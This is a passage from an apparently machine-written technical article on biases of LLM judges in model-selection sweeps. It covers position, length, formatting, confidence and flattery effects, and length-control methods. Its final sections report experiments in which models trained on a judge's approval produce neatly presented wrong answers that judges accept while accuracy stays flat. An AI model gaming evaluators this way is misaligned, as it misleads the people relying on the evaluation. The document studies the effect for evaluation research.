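| Qwen3-4B | 1,120 pairs | 44% | 2.2 | 3.2 times |
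| Llama 3 8B | 1,120 pairs | 76% | 1.0 | 18 times |

These multipliers are rough. Some flips are random, and the 2025 figures also count a change from a win to a tie. If the flips occur mostly where the two answers are about equally good, those prompts would do little to separate the versions even with an unbiased judge, and the true multipliers are lower. Still, the range is wide enough to matter when choosing a judge, since a small open model that is cheap per call may be expensive per usable verdict.

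### When the order does change the winner

Position bias doesn't cancel out if some candidates appear in the favoured position more often than others. With $p$ at 30%, a candidate that appears there on 60% of prompts gains a 6-point advantage over one that appears there on 40%.

A fixed order between candidates is worse. Suppose a team compares each new checkpoint with the best one so far and always shows the new one second. If the judge favours the second answer on 30% of prompts, a new checkpoint of equal quality scores 65%. It wins unless its true win rate is below about 29%, so the team will usually end up with one of the last checkpoints, whether or not training was still helping. If the judge favours the first answer instead, a newcomer needs a true win rate above 71%, and the team may never move past an early checkpoint. (The earlier rule of stopping when the win rate against the previous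 checkpoint falls is less exposed, because a constant bonus doesn't cause a fall.)

The position effect can also be stronger for some candidates than for others, most plausibly because their answers are closer in quality to the baseline's. For example, suppose one candidate has a true win rate of 50% against the baseline and a weaker one has 40%. The judge picks the answer in the favoured position, regardless of quality, on 40% of prompts for the first candidate and 20% for the second. If the baseline is always in that position, the better candidate scores 30% and the weaker one 32%. Averaging the scores from both orders restores the right ranking, at 50% and 42%.

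Position bias can still change which version wins after averaging over both orders. If two candidates have true win rates of 60% and 58%, and the judge follows position on 40% of prompts for the better one and 20% for the other, their average win rates are 56.0% and 56.4%, so the worse candidate wins. This reversal requires a small gap in quality and a large difference in the position effect, so it is probably rare.

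Some evidence suggests that position bias depends on how close the answers are in quality. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which shares its title with the 2026 paper by Sadman Kabir Soumik cited earlier, examined 15 judges. The judges compared answers from about 40 models with a fixed baseline, much as in a sweep. Position bias depended strongly on the quality gap between the answers and only weakly on their length. Repeated trials ruled out random variation as the explanation.

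However, part of the link between flip rates and the quality gap comes from how Shi and colleagues measured the gap. They defined it as the distance of a model's win rate from 50%, and they counted every pair with conflicting verdicts as a tie. A judge that flipped on every pair would therefore give every model a win rate of 50% and a quality gap of zero, however different the answers were. The rise in flip rates on JudgeBench supports the same link without this problem, although harder questions don't necessarily have answers that are closer in quality. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions, flipping less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

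If closeness does matter, comparing checkpoints with each other is the design most exposed to position bias, because checkpoints of one run tend to be similar. With a fixed baseline, each checkpoint's distance from the baseline matters instead. The later *Instruct-SkillMix* checkpoints, for example, were close to one another but well below their baseline.

### Why the published sizes disagree

The flip rate counts changes in both directions, whereas the net preference is the difference between the two. A judge that favours the first answer on some prompts and the second on as many others has no net preference, however often it flips. A higher flip rate means the comparison needs more prompts, but how much a fixed order skews the result depends on the net preference. Published estimates of the net preference range from almost none to nearly total.

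The lowest estimates of position bias come from Soumik's *Judging the Judges*, which tested five judges on 50 pairs of identical answers. Soumik subtracted the share of verdicts for the second answer from the share for the first, and no judge's result exceeded 0.04, a net difference of two pairs. But the judges could declare a tie, the obvious response to two identical texts, so a judge that relies on position only when it has to choose between different answers would pass this test.

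Norman and colleagues showed 21 judges real MT-Bench answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. It was 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of Soumik's five judges. Without ties, that equals 0.25 on Soumik's scale, so the two studies disagree about this model more than a direct comparison of their figures would show. Newer models were not always less biased, since GPT-5.4 had 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.004.

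Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also among the most repeatable judges, with test-retest reliability (agreement between repeated judgments of the same items) of 0.992 and 0.988. A judge that always picks the first answer would score perfectly on this measure, so a team cannot detect position bias only by rerunning its judge.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest 0.041 in that study. But *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model had an extreme preference for the second answer when it compared summaries from the SummEval dataset. Its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose the second summary in both orders for 794 of these pairs, and the first in both orders for only one. *BayesJudge* estimates that Haiku is about 110 times as likely to choose the second summary as the first when the two are otherwise equal. The ratio is about 3 for GPT-4o-mini and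 close to 1 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Differences in the task probably explain some of the contrast, since Shi and colleagues found that the direction of the same judge's bias could change from one task to another. The prompts also differed, and no experiment has separated the effects of task and prompt.

Reports conflict on which position GPT-4o-mini favours. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked it to compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. Answer A won the majority of trials on 21 questions (72%), which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the first answer. But the order was randomised across trials, and answer A always came from GPT-4o-mini itself, while answer B came from GPT-4o. The 72% is therefore weak evidence about position, because it may reflect the model's preference for its own answers, as Yagubyan partly acknowledges.

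### What order swapping recovers and what it loses

The standard remedy is order swapping, in which the judge sees each pair twice, with the answers exchanged the second time. *BayesJudge* contains a short derivation of why this works. Let $\theta$ be the strength of the judge's preference for the content of answer A over answer B, and $\beta$ its pull towards whichever answer comes first. The log-odds that the judge prefers A are

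$$\ell_{AB}=2\theta+2\beta \quad\text{with A first},\qquad \ell_{BA}=2\theta-2\beta \quad\text{with B first}.$$

Adding the two cancels $\beta$ and leaves $4\theta$. With only one order, we can measure only the sum of $\theta$ and $\beta$, so we can't tell a good answer from a well-placed one. But swapping removes only effects that change sign with the order. Any preference the judge has for headings applies in both positions, so it stays in $\theta$ along with quality.

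Many teams have the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders, keep the verdict if it is the same both times, and record a tie if it isn't. For a win rate, this is mostly the same as averaging the two verdicts, because a win and a loss average to half a point. But it discards how strongly the judge preferred each answer. Suppose the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. The verdicts conflict, so the team records a tie, although the average of 65% favours A.

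Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much information is lost in such ties. They used Llama 3.1 8B as the judge on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer, and gave half credit for ties. Combining the two final verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders before choosing a verdict raised it to 73.1%. For GPT-4o, in a similar comparison without a tie option, the gain was less than one point, so the method helps most with small judges whose verdicts often flip with the order. It also requires the probabilities behind the verdict, and Norman and colleagues note that most of the providers in their study do not expose them.

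In Soumik's tests, the tie rule raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points on MT-Bench, where the human labels include ties. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, it lowered agreement by 1.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.1 for GPT-4o. The drop on LLMBar would look smaller in a sweep, because LLMBar's scoring counts a tie as a full error, whereas a win rate gives it half a point.

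The number of ties also depends on the prompt. With the tie rule and a minimal prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 32.8% of the MT-Bench pairs, although its net position preference was close to zero in both studies that measured it. When Soumik asked it to score five criteria and reason step by step before giving a verdict, ties fell to 12.5%. Reasoning may not help every judge, since it made severe position bias more common in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

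## Do judges pick longer and more heavily formatted versions?

Judges probably do in many sweeps, because candidates often differ in length and formatting, and many judges give higher scores to longer, more heavily formatted answers. A model that writes long, bulleted answers does so on most prompts, whereas factual slips appear only on some. Averaging over 100 or 1,000 prompts therefore doesn't remove the extra points the model gets for length and formatting.

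### Which settings change the length of answers

Training data can greatly change the length of a model's answers. Kaur and colleagues replaced 20% of the answers in a 2,000-example training set with one-paragraph answers. On AlpacaEval 2, the model trained on the altered set wrote 1,746 characters per answer, 38% fewer than the 2,817 from the model trained on the original set. With a second version of their dataset, the length fell 20%, from 2,936 characters to 2,336.

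Drawing a new sample of the same kind of data changes answer length much less. The team trained four models on separate sets of 1,000 examples, all made by the same method. The models' average answer lengths ranged only from 2,657 to 2,835 characters, with a standard deviation of about 3% of the mean. The winner's excess length grows with the square of the spread in length among the candidates, so a judge's bias toward length affects a sweep over data recipes far more than a sweep over samples from one recipe.

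The preference-optimization method also affects answer length. DPO compares answers by their total log-probability relative to the starting model, and this total varies more for long answers than for short ones. Two related methods, SimPO and LN-DPO, divide by the number of tokens in the answer. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, searched over epochs, learning rates and each method's own settings for Phi-3 Medium. At each method's best settings, DPO's answers averaged 119.8 tokens, while those from LN-DPO and SimPO were 15.9% and 22.9% shorter.

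The three winners were almost equal in measured quality. SimPO's answers beat DPO's on 51.1% of prompts. Even a mild preference for length in a judge could have decided that result, because the candidates differed much more in length than in quality. This evidence is indirect, because a reward model scored the answers, and it slightly favoured the method with the shortest ones.

The number of epochs seems to affect answer length mainly at the start of a run. In the 15-checkpoint run described earlier, Kaur and colleagues recorded both raw and length-controlled win rates. On the held-out prompts, the raw rate was 13 points higher than the length-controlled rate at epoch 1, 35 points higher at epoch 3, and around 30 points higher from epoch 7 onward. This suggests that the answers grew longer relative to the reference answers over the first three epochs and then changed little.

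Both metrics selected epoch 11 on those prompts, so length did not decide the choice. But adjusting for length did change how strong the model appeared. A seven-billion-parameter model trained to imitate GPT-4-Turbo had a raw win rate of 82.3% against GPT-4-Turbo and a length-adjusted win rate of 52.8%.

### A choice that reverses with the metric

In another comparison, Kaur and colleagues trained the same base model on parts of Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 instructions with machine-written answers. One part was the 1,000 examples with the longest original answers, a selection rule that earlier researchers had recommended. Another was 1,000 random examples. GPT-4-Turbo wrote new answers for both.

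| Training examples | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 longest | 35.2% | 19.6% | 6.99 | −43.3 |
| 1,000 random | 20.9% | 23.5% | 6.93 | −55.4 |

A team choosing by raw win rate would keep the model trained on the longest examples, which leads by 14 points, but a team choosing by length-controlled win rate would keep the other model, which leads by 4. The two models score almost the same on MT-Bench. The model trained on the longest examples also leads on WildBench, which Kaur and colleagues ran without its optional length penalty.

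This comparison is between training recipes that deliberately differ in the length of their examples, not between checkpoints of one run. The 14-point gap is far too large to be luck on 805 prompts, but the 4-point gap is less certain. The same reversal appears in a second pair of models, trained on older GPT-4 answers. The model trained on the 5,000 longest examples had a higher raw win rate than the one trained on a random sample of about 5,000 (13.0% to 8.7%), but a lower win rate with length control (8.9% to 11.1%).

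The paper's main claim also depends on the adjustment for length. By raw win rate, the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples did slightly better than 1,000 examples from a version of the team's own method, 35.2% to 33.9%. With length controlled, the team's examples did better, 27.5% to 19.6%.

### How strongly judges reward markdown and length

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested for a preference for formatting by having Gemini 2.5 Flash write 50 answers in two forms with the same content, one in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and one in plain prose. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. To test for a preference for length, Soumik used 50 pairs in which one answer expanded the other and was meant to add no new facts. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the markdown or longer answer minus the share for the other, so they run from −1 to +1.

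| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Soumik ran these judges between April and June 2025, and developers have since released newer ones. With 50 pairs, a length score near zero has a standard error of up to 0.14, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter text may be due to chance. The scores also depend on the instructions. When the prompt required step-by-step reasoning, Claude's score rose to +0.06 and GPT-4o's to +0.26. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the text meant to be an expansion was shorter than the original, and Soumik counted whichever text was actually longer as the longer version.

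The markdown scores are larger and are based on twice as many judgments. To check whether people share the preference, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two forms for 30 of the pairs. They picked markdown 57% of the time. Four of the five judges picked it for 73% to 97% of the same pairs, while GPT-4o was close to the human rate at 53%. The human rate has a margin of error of about 13 points, and the two people agreed on only 53% of pairs. The most extreme judges differ from these two readers by well over that margin, but a judge at 73% is barely outside it.

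The preference for markdown also varied with the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics questions, but for creative writing Claude had no net preference and GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45). Formatting therefore has more influence on which checkpoint a team selects if it validates mostly on technical prompts than if it uses stories and letters.

A rough calculation shows how much such a preference could affect a sweep. If two answers have the same content and there are no ties, a score of +0.76 means that the judge picks the markdown version 88% of the time, 38 points more than it would with no preference. If one candidate formats 60% of its answers and another 40%, the difference adds 7.6 points of win rate, several times the gap between the later checkpoints in the *Instruct-SkillMix* run. Real answers also differ in content, and formatting will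 matter less where one answer is clearly better, so 7.6 points is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

### Why another study found almost no length bias

Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no link between length and verdict. For each of 21 judges, they calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on the existing answer pairs in MT-Bench. The correlations ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0103. Even at the highest correlation, an answer one standard deviation longer wins only about half a percentage point more often. Llama 3.3 70B, which had the strongest length preference in Soumik's test, had a correlation of 0.0011.

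Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the answer pairs. Soumik's pairs had nearly the same content, but the longer answers averaged 2.8 times the length of the shorter ones, so even a weak preference for length could settle the verdict. MT-Bench answers come from different models and differ in qualities such as accuracy and relevance, so length has less effect on the verdict. A correlation over such pairs also reflects both the judge's preference for length and the quality of the answers. If the longer answers were worse on average, a judge that preferred length could still show a correlation of zero.

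These differences may not fully explain the results, because the correlations are surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, chance would typically produce correlations around 0.02 in either direction, yet all 21 judges are below 0.011. On a general chat benchmark, even an unbiased judge might show some positive correlation, because fuller answers are often better.

One possible cause is how the researchers handled the two presentation orders. They may have recorded each verdict by position but not reversed the sign of the length difference when they swapped the answers. If so, the two halves of the data would cancel for a judge that picked the same answer both times, however strongly it favoured longer answers. Norman and colleagues don't explain this step in their main text, so this is a guess. They do warn against generalising from a single prompt and a single way of measuring length.

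In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) measured length preference in 12,249 ordinary pairs of answers to scientific questions. Their regression separated length from other features, including how much content one answer had that the other lacked. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B strongly favoured longer answers, while Skywork-Critic-70B, a model trained specifically to judge, showed almost no length preference. Among the researchers who had voted on the same pairs, an answer one standard deviation longer won 1.2 points less often, a difference not distinguishable from zero.

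Neither Soumik's constructed pairs nor Norman and colleagues' natural ones match what someone running a sweep typically compares. Checkpoints from one run give answers of similar quality, as in Soumik's pairs, but their lengths may differ by a few percent instead of by a factor of nearly three. No published estimate seems to cover answers of similar quality with such small differences in length.

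### *Style Outweighs Substance* and later evidence

The best-known claim that judges put style first comes from *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024). Using Arena-Hard, they asked the judge to rate answers on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, as well as overall. Across the models they compared, the style rating had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall rating for four judges, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same judge gave all the ratings. A judge that forms a general impression and then picks a style score to match would produce the same correlation.

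In a second, more direct experiment, they made one kind of change at a time to all the answers from their top-scoring model, a version of Llama 3 8B, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results.

| Alteration | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording, no unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact made false in each answer | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible, with the factual claims kept | 63% |
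| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge penalised the model far less for including a false statement in every answer than for being brief. Feuer and colleagues concluded that judges give more weight to style than to correctness. But a judge may also be lenient towards errors because it doesn't notice them, and GPT-4o-mini often misses them. In Norman and colleagues' tests on JudgeBench, it chose the correct answer in 67.6% of the pairs on which it gave a verdict, compared with 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026. The 13% penalty is therefore weak evidence of how a strong current judge would treat a false claim.

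The evidence about presentation has held up better. Soumik's test removed the difference in content that compression may have introduced, and four of the five judges still strongly preferred markdown. Results since 2024 also vary more between judges than the 2024 paper suggested. GPT-4o was nearly neutral on formatting, and Skywork-Critic-70B was nearly neutral on length.

### How length control works

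When Hou and colleagues added an instruction to ignore length, at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same. AlpacaEval 2 keeps the verdicts and adjusts the win rate for length afterwards, using a method that Dubois and colleagues published in 2024.

The method fits a logistic regression to the verdicts. For candidate $c$ and prompt $x$, it models the probability that the judge prefers the candidate's answer to the baseline's as

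$$P_c(x)=\sigma\!\left(\theta_c+\phi_c\tanh\frac{\Delta_x}{s}+\psi_c\gamma_x\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Here $\theta_c$ is the candidate's general strength relative to the baseline. $\Delta_x$ is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's on that prompt, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and $\phi_c$ is the effect of length on the verdict. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so an extremely long answer affects the verdict hardly more than a fairly long one. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the prompt's difficulty, estimated from many models' results, and $\psi_c$ is how much that difficulty affects this candidate.

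After fitting the model, the method sets the length term to zero on every prompt and averages what is left:

$$\mathrm{LC}(c)=\frac{100}{n}\sum_x\sigma\!\left(\theta_c+\psi_c\gamma_x\right).$$

Suppose that on one prompt the strength and difficulty terms add up to −1.4 and the length term is +0.8. The predicted chance of winning is σ(−0.6), or 35%. Without the length term, it is σ(−1.4), or 20%. These are close to the two scores of the model trained on the longest Alpaca examples. Removing the length term raised the score of the model trained on random examples from 20.9% to 23.5%, which suggests that its answers were somewhat shorter than the baseline's.

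Controlling for length leaves the judge's other biases in the score. If the judge favors headings, a confident tone or familiar phrasing, $\theta_c$ includes the effect of those traits along with accuracy and helpfulness. The adjustment affects these traits only to the extent that they correlate with length, as heavy use of bullet points may. A length-controlled sweep can therefore still select the candidate with the most markdown.

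The regression is also least able to correct for length when a candidate consistently writes long answers. It learns $\phi_c$ by comparing prompts on which the candidate's answer was much longer than the baseline's with prompts on which it was not. If the candidate's answer is much longer on every prompt, the tanh term is always close to 1, and the regression cannot separate the effect of length from other reasons the candidate wins.

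### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024 the team behind Chatbot Arena extended the idea to formatting. Their ranking already came from a model in which each system has a strength $\beta$ and the stronger one tends to win the vote. Style control adds four terms to it:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\!\left(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k d_k\right),\qquad d_k=\frac{f_k(A)-f_k(B)}{f_k(A)+f_k(B)} .$$

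The four features $f_k$ are the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headings, bold passages and list items. The team puts the differences $d_k$ on a common scale before fitting. The $\gamma_k$ here are style effects and are unrelated to AlpacaEval's prompt difficulty. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths $\beta$, so it compares the systems as if their answers had the same length and the same amount of formatting.

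Unlike AlpacaEval's $\phi_c$, the coefficients $\gamma_k$ are the same for all models. The regression estimates them from the votes on every pair, so the estimate for a model with unusually uniform answers can come from the other models. On Chatbot Arena, the coefficients describe human voters' preferences. A team could measure an AI judge's preferences by fitting the same regression to its verdicts on all the candidates in a sweep.

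The adjustment covers only the features the team counted, so the effects of tables, code blocks, emoji, flattery and tone remain in $\beta$. It also counts a useful heading the same as a pointless one.

### When readers want the extra length

Readers sometimes have good reason to prefer longer or more structured answers. Soumik included 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text. The judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases, and most readers would surely agree. When discussing the results by subject, Soumik also suggests that headings and lists may help in technical explanations. The 57% human rate for markdown combines all subjects, so people may have a stronger and reasonable preference for it in some of them.

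The objection to both kinds of control is that they treat such benefits as bias. A regression can show that longer answers win more often, but not why. If they win partly because they contain more of what the reader asked for, setting the length term to zero removes the credit for that content as well as the credit for padding.

Hou and colleagues measured length and content separately. Their human voters had no reliable preference for length itself, but they did prefer answers with more unique content, by 4.2 points per standard deviation. AlpacaEval's regression has no term for content, and because longer answers usually contain more, its estimate of the effect of length includes some of the effect of content.

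Shortening the training answers to one paragraph lowered the length-controlled win rate for both datasets, from 31.6% to 23.9% for the first and from 36.2% to 31.6% for the second. If the length control had removed the whole effect of length, these drops would mean that the shorter answers were worse. For the second dataset, though, the MT-Bench score rose from 7.20 to 7.32 and the WildBench score hardly changed, so either the loss in quality was small or the length control had removed only part of the effect.

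Which model should win can depend on how much of the length effect reflects content that readers value. In the Alpaca comparison, a rough calculation that treats each win rate as a single probability puts the length term at about +0.8 for the model trained on the longest examples and −0.15 for the one trained on random examples. If none of the effect reflects valued content, the length-controlled ranking is right, with the longest-example model at 19.6% and the random-example model at 23.5%. If half of it does, the fair scores would be about 27% and 22%, and the longest-example model should win. The two models tie when the share is about a quarter, and only people who read the answers can tell whether the true share is above or below that.

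## Do judges pick versions that sound confident or flatter the user?

Judges often mark down answers that express doubt, and many choose a worse answer if it flatters the user. Strong judges do both much less than weak ones. A judge without an answer key also accepts wrong answers that look right, so a version can score higher if its mistakes are more convincing.

### Three traits that are easy to confuse

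Confident wording, flattery and plausible errors are different traits, though they can occur together. Suppose a user asks whether 17 × 24 is 398, when it is 408. "It is definitely 408" is confident and correct. "Yes, 398, great work" flatters the user and agrees with a mistake. An answer that correctly works out 17 × 20 as 340, but then adds 58 for 17 × 4 instead of 68 and gets 398, contains a plausible error, even if its tone is neutral.

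Candidates in a sweep can differ in these traits. Some developers train models to express uncertainty, so candidates trained on different data may hedge more or less often. How much a candidate flatters users can depend on how much weight its training gives to their approval. Plausible errors can vary even between runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices.

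### How judges treat expressions of doubt

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests how an answer's wording affects judges, separately from its correctness. The judge models it tested are now outdated. The researchers took the 20 most common expressions of certainty in language-model output, such as "very confidently", and the 20 most common expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure". GPT-4o added these phrases to existing answers without changing the facts, and people checked the results.

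In one part of the test, each judge saw a factual question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model was correct. The table shows how often the judges accepted 844 correct answers from GPT-4.

| Judge | Plain wording | With certainty added | With doubt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
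| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Even with the reference answer in the prompt, GPT-4o rejected many more correct answers when they expressed doubt. The penalty ranged from 6.6 points for answers from New Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot, to 19.0 points for answers from GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more of GPT-4's correct answers when they expressed doubt.

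In the other part, judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 823 instructions, in both orders. When the correct answer expressed doubt and the incorrect one was plain, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3% for GPT-4o and from 77.0% to 46.8% for Llama 3 8B. Adding expressions of certainty to the correct answer lowered accuracy less, to 90.9% and 67.4%. These judges tended to prefer plain answers most, then emphatic ones, then hedged ones. In a sweep, they would favour a candidate that rarely hedges over one that constantly expresses certainty.

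Some of this penalty may be fair. The researchers added the phrases whether or not the model had reason to be unsure, and some results were awkward, such as "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds." A reader who asks for the first prime number above 50 gains nothing from "I'm not sure" before the correct answer. The wording barely affected people grading factual answers against a reference, with accuracies of 87.3% for plain and confident answers and 87.0% for doubtful ones. But they were checking correctness, so their grades don't show which answers they would prefer.

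A useful model would express doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong, but it could lose a sweep to a version that admits doubt less often. Suppose two candidates each answer 80% of questions correctly, and one of them hedges all its wrong answers and one in eight of its correct ones. The hedging candidate's pass rate would be 3.2 points lower with GPT-4o's acceptance rates for GPT-4's answers, and 1.7 points lower with those for New Bing's answers. Either difference could decide a sweep of nearly equal candidates.

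The researchers also compared two whole models. Llama 3 70B, acting as the judge, preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers. Of EMBER's tests, this is the closest to choosing a version, although few candidates in a real sweep would differ so much in how often they hedge.

### Assertiveness and sycophancy in newer judges

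Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested more recent judges with their benchmark JudgeBiasBench. They started with pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. To test for assertiveness bias, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash remove or weaken the confident tone of the better answer and add such a tone to the worse one. To test for sycophancy bias, they had it do the same with flattery and agreement with the user. They kept only the rewritten pairs for which Gemini 2.5 Pro still picked the answer people had chosen, which left 351 pairs for assertiveness and 295 for sycophancy.

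The score is the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting. An unaffected judge would score zero.

| Judge | Assertiveness | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% | 39.7% |
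| JudgeLM-7B | 26.3% | 38.8% |
| Selene-1-Mini 8B | 43.8% | 30.0% |
| Auto-J-13B | 45.5% | 50.3% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 68.4% | 45.4% |

Developers fine-tuned the last four models specifically to judge, and these did worse than the large general-purpose models. Seven reward models scored between 6.3% and 28.1% on assertiveness and between 10.5% and 20.5% on sycophancy. Some other features influenced the best judges more than confidence and flattery did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored 22.1% for attractive formatting.

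Suppose one candidate in a sweep flatters the user on 30% more prompts than its rivals do, and would lose half of those comparisons on merit. Its win rate would rise by about 1.2 points at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate and about 4 points at Qwen3-8B's. Real differences in tone are probably milder than those created by rewriting, which would make the gains smaller.

The scores also include changes in verdict that have nothing to do with bias. Across the benchmark's twelve biases, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts changed from right to wrong, but 291 changed from wrong to right. Much of the change therefore had no consistent direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts changed mostly from right to wrong (1,087, compared with 118 from wrong to right).

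The filtering step could have the opposite effect. If confident wording misled Gemini 2.5 Pro on a pair, the researchers would have discarded that pair, even though the same wording might have misled other judges. The ranking of strong and weak judges is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was a judge in both studies, so their results can be roughly compared. In EMBER, about 21% of its correct verdicts became wrong when the correct answer expressed doubt and the incorrect one expressed certainty. The figure for assertiveness in JudgeBiasBench was 35%. One likely reason for the difference is that JudgeBiasBench used ordinary preference pairs, whose answers are closer in quality than a correct and an incorrect answer. Because JudgeBiasBench changed both answers at once, it can't show whether judges reward confidence or only penalise its absence. EMBER's results suggest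 that judges penalise doubt more than they reward confidence.

### When training makes errors more convincing

A judge may also prefer a version because its mistakes are harder to notice. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Chenyu Zhou, 2026) studied this with grade-school math problems whose answers are single numbers. The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer but no reference answer. A program checked each answer against the key, but neither the judge nor the training process had access to the results.

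In the main experiment, the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged them itself. It was then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the judge accepted 93.8% of answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 71.6%, but accuracy barely changed, going from 20.9% to 20.2%.

Accuracy was so low because Zhou turned off the model's extended reasoning and had it return only a final answer with a brief explanation. Zhou did this to give the judge many wrong answers to assess. With reasoning allowed, the model was right about 84% of the time, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only 8.6 points.

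Zhou tested whether the model's errors had become more persuasive by having the original judge grade wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 problems, the judge accepted 65% of the earlier errors and 89% of the later ones. The later errors it accepted were neatly laid out, but the arithmetic was wrong. They were also shorter on average, so a preference for length does not explain the result. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed.

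The errors also misled judges that were not used in the training. Gemma 3 12B accepted 92% of the model's wrong answers, up from 76%, and the larger Qwen3-14B accepted 77%, up from 57%. Zhou also proves that a panel of such judges can share the same weakness.

This is indirect evidence about sweeps because the model trained on the judge's verdicts. But one of Zhou's follow-up experiments was close to a sweep. Zhou repeated the procedure with Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge, in five runs with different random seeds, and tested each finished version on 256 problems.

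| Version | Judge's pass rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, typical run | 65.2% | 24.2% |
| Run 0 | 81.3% | 23.4% |
| Run 1 | 86.3% | 23.4% |
| Run 2 | 59.8% | 23.0% |
| Run 3 | 81.6% | 25.4% |
| Run 4 | 64.1% | 24.2% |

Zhou did not use these figures to choose a version, but a team that chose by pass rate would keep run 1. The judge rates it 26.5 points above run 2, although run 1 solved only one more problem out of 256. A different judge would probably have made the same mistake, since Qwen3-4B accepted 64% of run 1's wrong answers and 31% of run 2's. These differences might be much smaller in a sweep where no version has trained on a judge's verdicts.

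### Selecting convincing errors without training

Zhou also tested selection by itself. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems and then judged its own programs. For each problem, Zhou kept a program that the judge accepted, if there was one, and ran hidden tests to see whether it worked.

With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 points higher than the share that passed the tests. When the judge chose among 16 programs, the gap grew to 58.8 points (95% interval 50.6 to 66.9). The gap grew because the judge's pass rate rose sharply, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests hardly changed, from 27% to 29%.

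A stronger judge, Qwen3-8B, reduced the gap to 37.8 points on the same programs. The instructions to the judge could matter even more. With a strict prompt, Llama 3.1 8B rejected so many working programs that its pass rate for the chosen programs was 10.6 points below the true success rate, while with a lenient prompt it was 72.2 points above.

Zhou found a similar but smaller effect on 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. When Ministral-3-8B judged its own answers under a strict prompt, with 16 answers per problem, the gap was 34.8 points. That figure is less certain because about a third of the answers had no final result that the program could read.

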